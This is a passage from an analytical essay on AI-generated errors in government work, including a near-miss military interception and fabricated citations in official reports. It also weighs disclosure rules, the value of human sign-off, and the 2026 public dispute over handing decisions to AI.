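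CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the Pentagon declined to comment.

Many outlets repeated the story, but their reports add little support because they relied on CNN, and some added mistakes. McIntosh gives the date of CNN's report as the date of the incident. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with finding the error, while the CNN passage credits officials.

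If the sources are right, people with the authority to order an interception nearly acted on a false claim about the cargo. Their authority did not make the claim any more likely to be true. Some officials prevented the operation by tracing the claim to its origin in time.

### References that don't exist

Between July 2025 and April 2026, readers found false references in official documents on three continents. A White House report from May 2025 contained similar errors.

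| Document | Known errors | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review for the Australian government | Non-existent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment | Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee |
| White House assessment of children's health | Non-existent studies and misattributed findings | The White House issued a corrected version |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least 6 of 67 academic citations | The minister withdrew the whole draft |
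| Two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 26 of 492 footnotes in one of the reports | ENISA edited the references |

The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay part of an A$440,000 contract to review the system that automates penalties for Australian jobseekers. The corrected version of the review disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* notes that dozens of footnotes in a White House assessment contained a marker left by OpenAI's tools. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the country's minister Solly Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

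heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* describes how researchers at a German university became suspicious of reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when links in them didn't work. One supposed link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. "All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers. ENISA said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions".

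A spot check would probably have found an error in either document. Checking 20 of the 67 South African citations at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six known fabrications. Checking 30 of the 492 footnotes in the ENISA report at random would have had an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 26 that were wrong.

No similar check can detect a weak judgement. The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), describes criminals increasingly attacking companies that supply services to others, and gives greater efficiency as the "highly likely" reason. That judgement may well be right, but if the evidence supported only "possibly", every link could still work and the sentence would look just as professional.

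The organisations disagreed about what false references imply for the rest of a document. The Australian department said the substance and recommendations of Deloitte's review hadn't changed, and the White House said its report had formatting problems that didn't negate it. Malatsi said the failure was not just a technical issue and had compromised the draft policy's credibility. A conclusion can be correct even if a citation is false, but if nobody opened the sources, readers have less reason to think that anybody tested the conclusions. Malatsi's response was therefore more reasonable, unless someone could show independent support for the policy.

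False references can be a warning sign of a careless report, but better software could remove that sign. Suppose half of all reports are careless, 60% of careless reports contain a false reference, and careful reports contain none. A reference list with no false entries then lowers the chance that a report is careless from 50% to about 29%. If software corrects the references in every report, a clean list leaves that chance at 50%. The references would be more useful, but they would no longer help readers spot careless judgement elsewhere in the report.

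### What governments require

Governments have introduced several kinds of rule for their own use of AI.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public |
| A responsible official | Australia's policy on AI in government requires agencies to designate accountable officials |
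| Records | The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, provides for high-risk systems to keep automatic logs |
| A right to challenge | A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 told US agencies to offer human review and appeals, where appropriate, to people harmed by decisions that used high-impact AI |

Disclosing AI use warns readers that they may need to check for errors typical of AI. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials learned of the chatbot's role only at the last moment, and disclosure would have prompted questions earlier. A log of the prompts and answers would let an investigator see whether the analyst had asked a neutral question or invited an alarming answer, but neither measure would show whether the answer was correct.

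Most rights to challenge AI concern decisions about individuals. Someone who loses a benefit, for example, may be able to ask an official to reconsider the decision. A strategy or consultant's review usually doesn't decide an individual's case, so citizens who object to it depend on public consultation, freedom of information requests, the press and the courts. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* notes that Australia's AI ethics framework made "contestability" a core principle, but that the way to put it into practice depends heavily on the context.

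South Africa's procedure gave outsiders a chance to check the draft policy before it took effect. The government published the draft on April 10, 2026 and invited comments until June 10. ITWeb credits the news outlet News24 with discovering the fictitious sources, which internal checks had missed. Malatsi announced the draft's withdrawal on April 26.

Military intelligence can't usually go through public consultation, so its legitimacy has to depend more on internal rules. The 2025 White House memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's report, several US officials said that different parts of the government were using different AI tools under different orders and safety standards.

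### What a signature adds

Many rules require a person to approve AI-assisted work. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact on people is high. Approval makes somebody responsible, but it adds scrutiny only if that person examines the work and can reject it.

Senior officials approved some of the documents that contained false references. South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft policy on March 25 and April 1 (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). Boutemeur and colleagues thank several networks of national officials and industry experts for their feedback and "validation". The Cabinet and these reviewers may have improved the documents in other ways, but checking footnotes was probably not their job. Spending one minute on each of the 492 footnotes in one ENISA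 report would take more than eight hours.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system seem acceptable while shifting blame onto the people who operate it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

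A government could measure how well an official's signature indicates that a draft is sound by planting known errors in some drafts. Suppose officials sign 95% of sound drafts and 90% of drafts with a serious planted error. If half of the drafts are sound, a signature raises the chance that a draft is sound from 50% to only 51%. If officials sign only 30% of the faulty drafts, a signature raises the chance to 76%. This test works for false figures and invented references, but less well for judgements, because experts may disagree about which drafts contain an error.

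Holding people responsible has some value even without extra scrutiny. Malatsi promised to hold those responsible to account, and Deloitte lost part of its fee, which gives both organisations a reason to check more carefully next time. But accountability afterwards would have done little good if the US military had boarded the Chinese ship and started a war. McIntosh cites Rachel George's point that a threat assessment lacks the "backstop" that an appeal provides in court.

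A public hearing could test the board's understanding of the Northside report better than a signature would. Residents could ask why the comparison with other cities was fair, or what evidence would change the board's mind. A member who had only skimmed the report would struggle to answer. Good answers wouldn't prove the forecast correct, but they would give residents and their experts reasoning they could dispute.

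### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how far people should hand decisions to future AI systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. Supporters argue that once AI is clearly better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if they are statistically safer than human drivers.

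Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from humans. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

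Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the day the article appeared. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that people should never trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026)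 noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic's CEO accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Anthropic and its rivals all sell systems that do more and more work without human help, so their public statements are weak evidence of how much control people will keep.

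In his main argument, Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposes the first and thinks the second is often desirable. His statement about legitimacy is close to Estlund's position, since he denies that better decisions alone would give AI a right to govern. The distinction also explains why self-driving cars are a poor model for government. Researchers can count crashes per mile, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but people disagree about how to measure a fair distribution of resources.

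The line is harder to draw for policy advice. Writing a report on Northside is a task, and a model can do all of it without any formal power over the hospital. But if the board signs the recommendation without the time or knowledge to question it, the model has in effect made the decision, although nobody gave it the right to.
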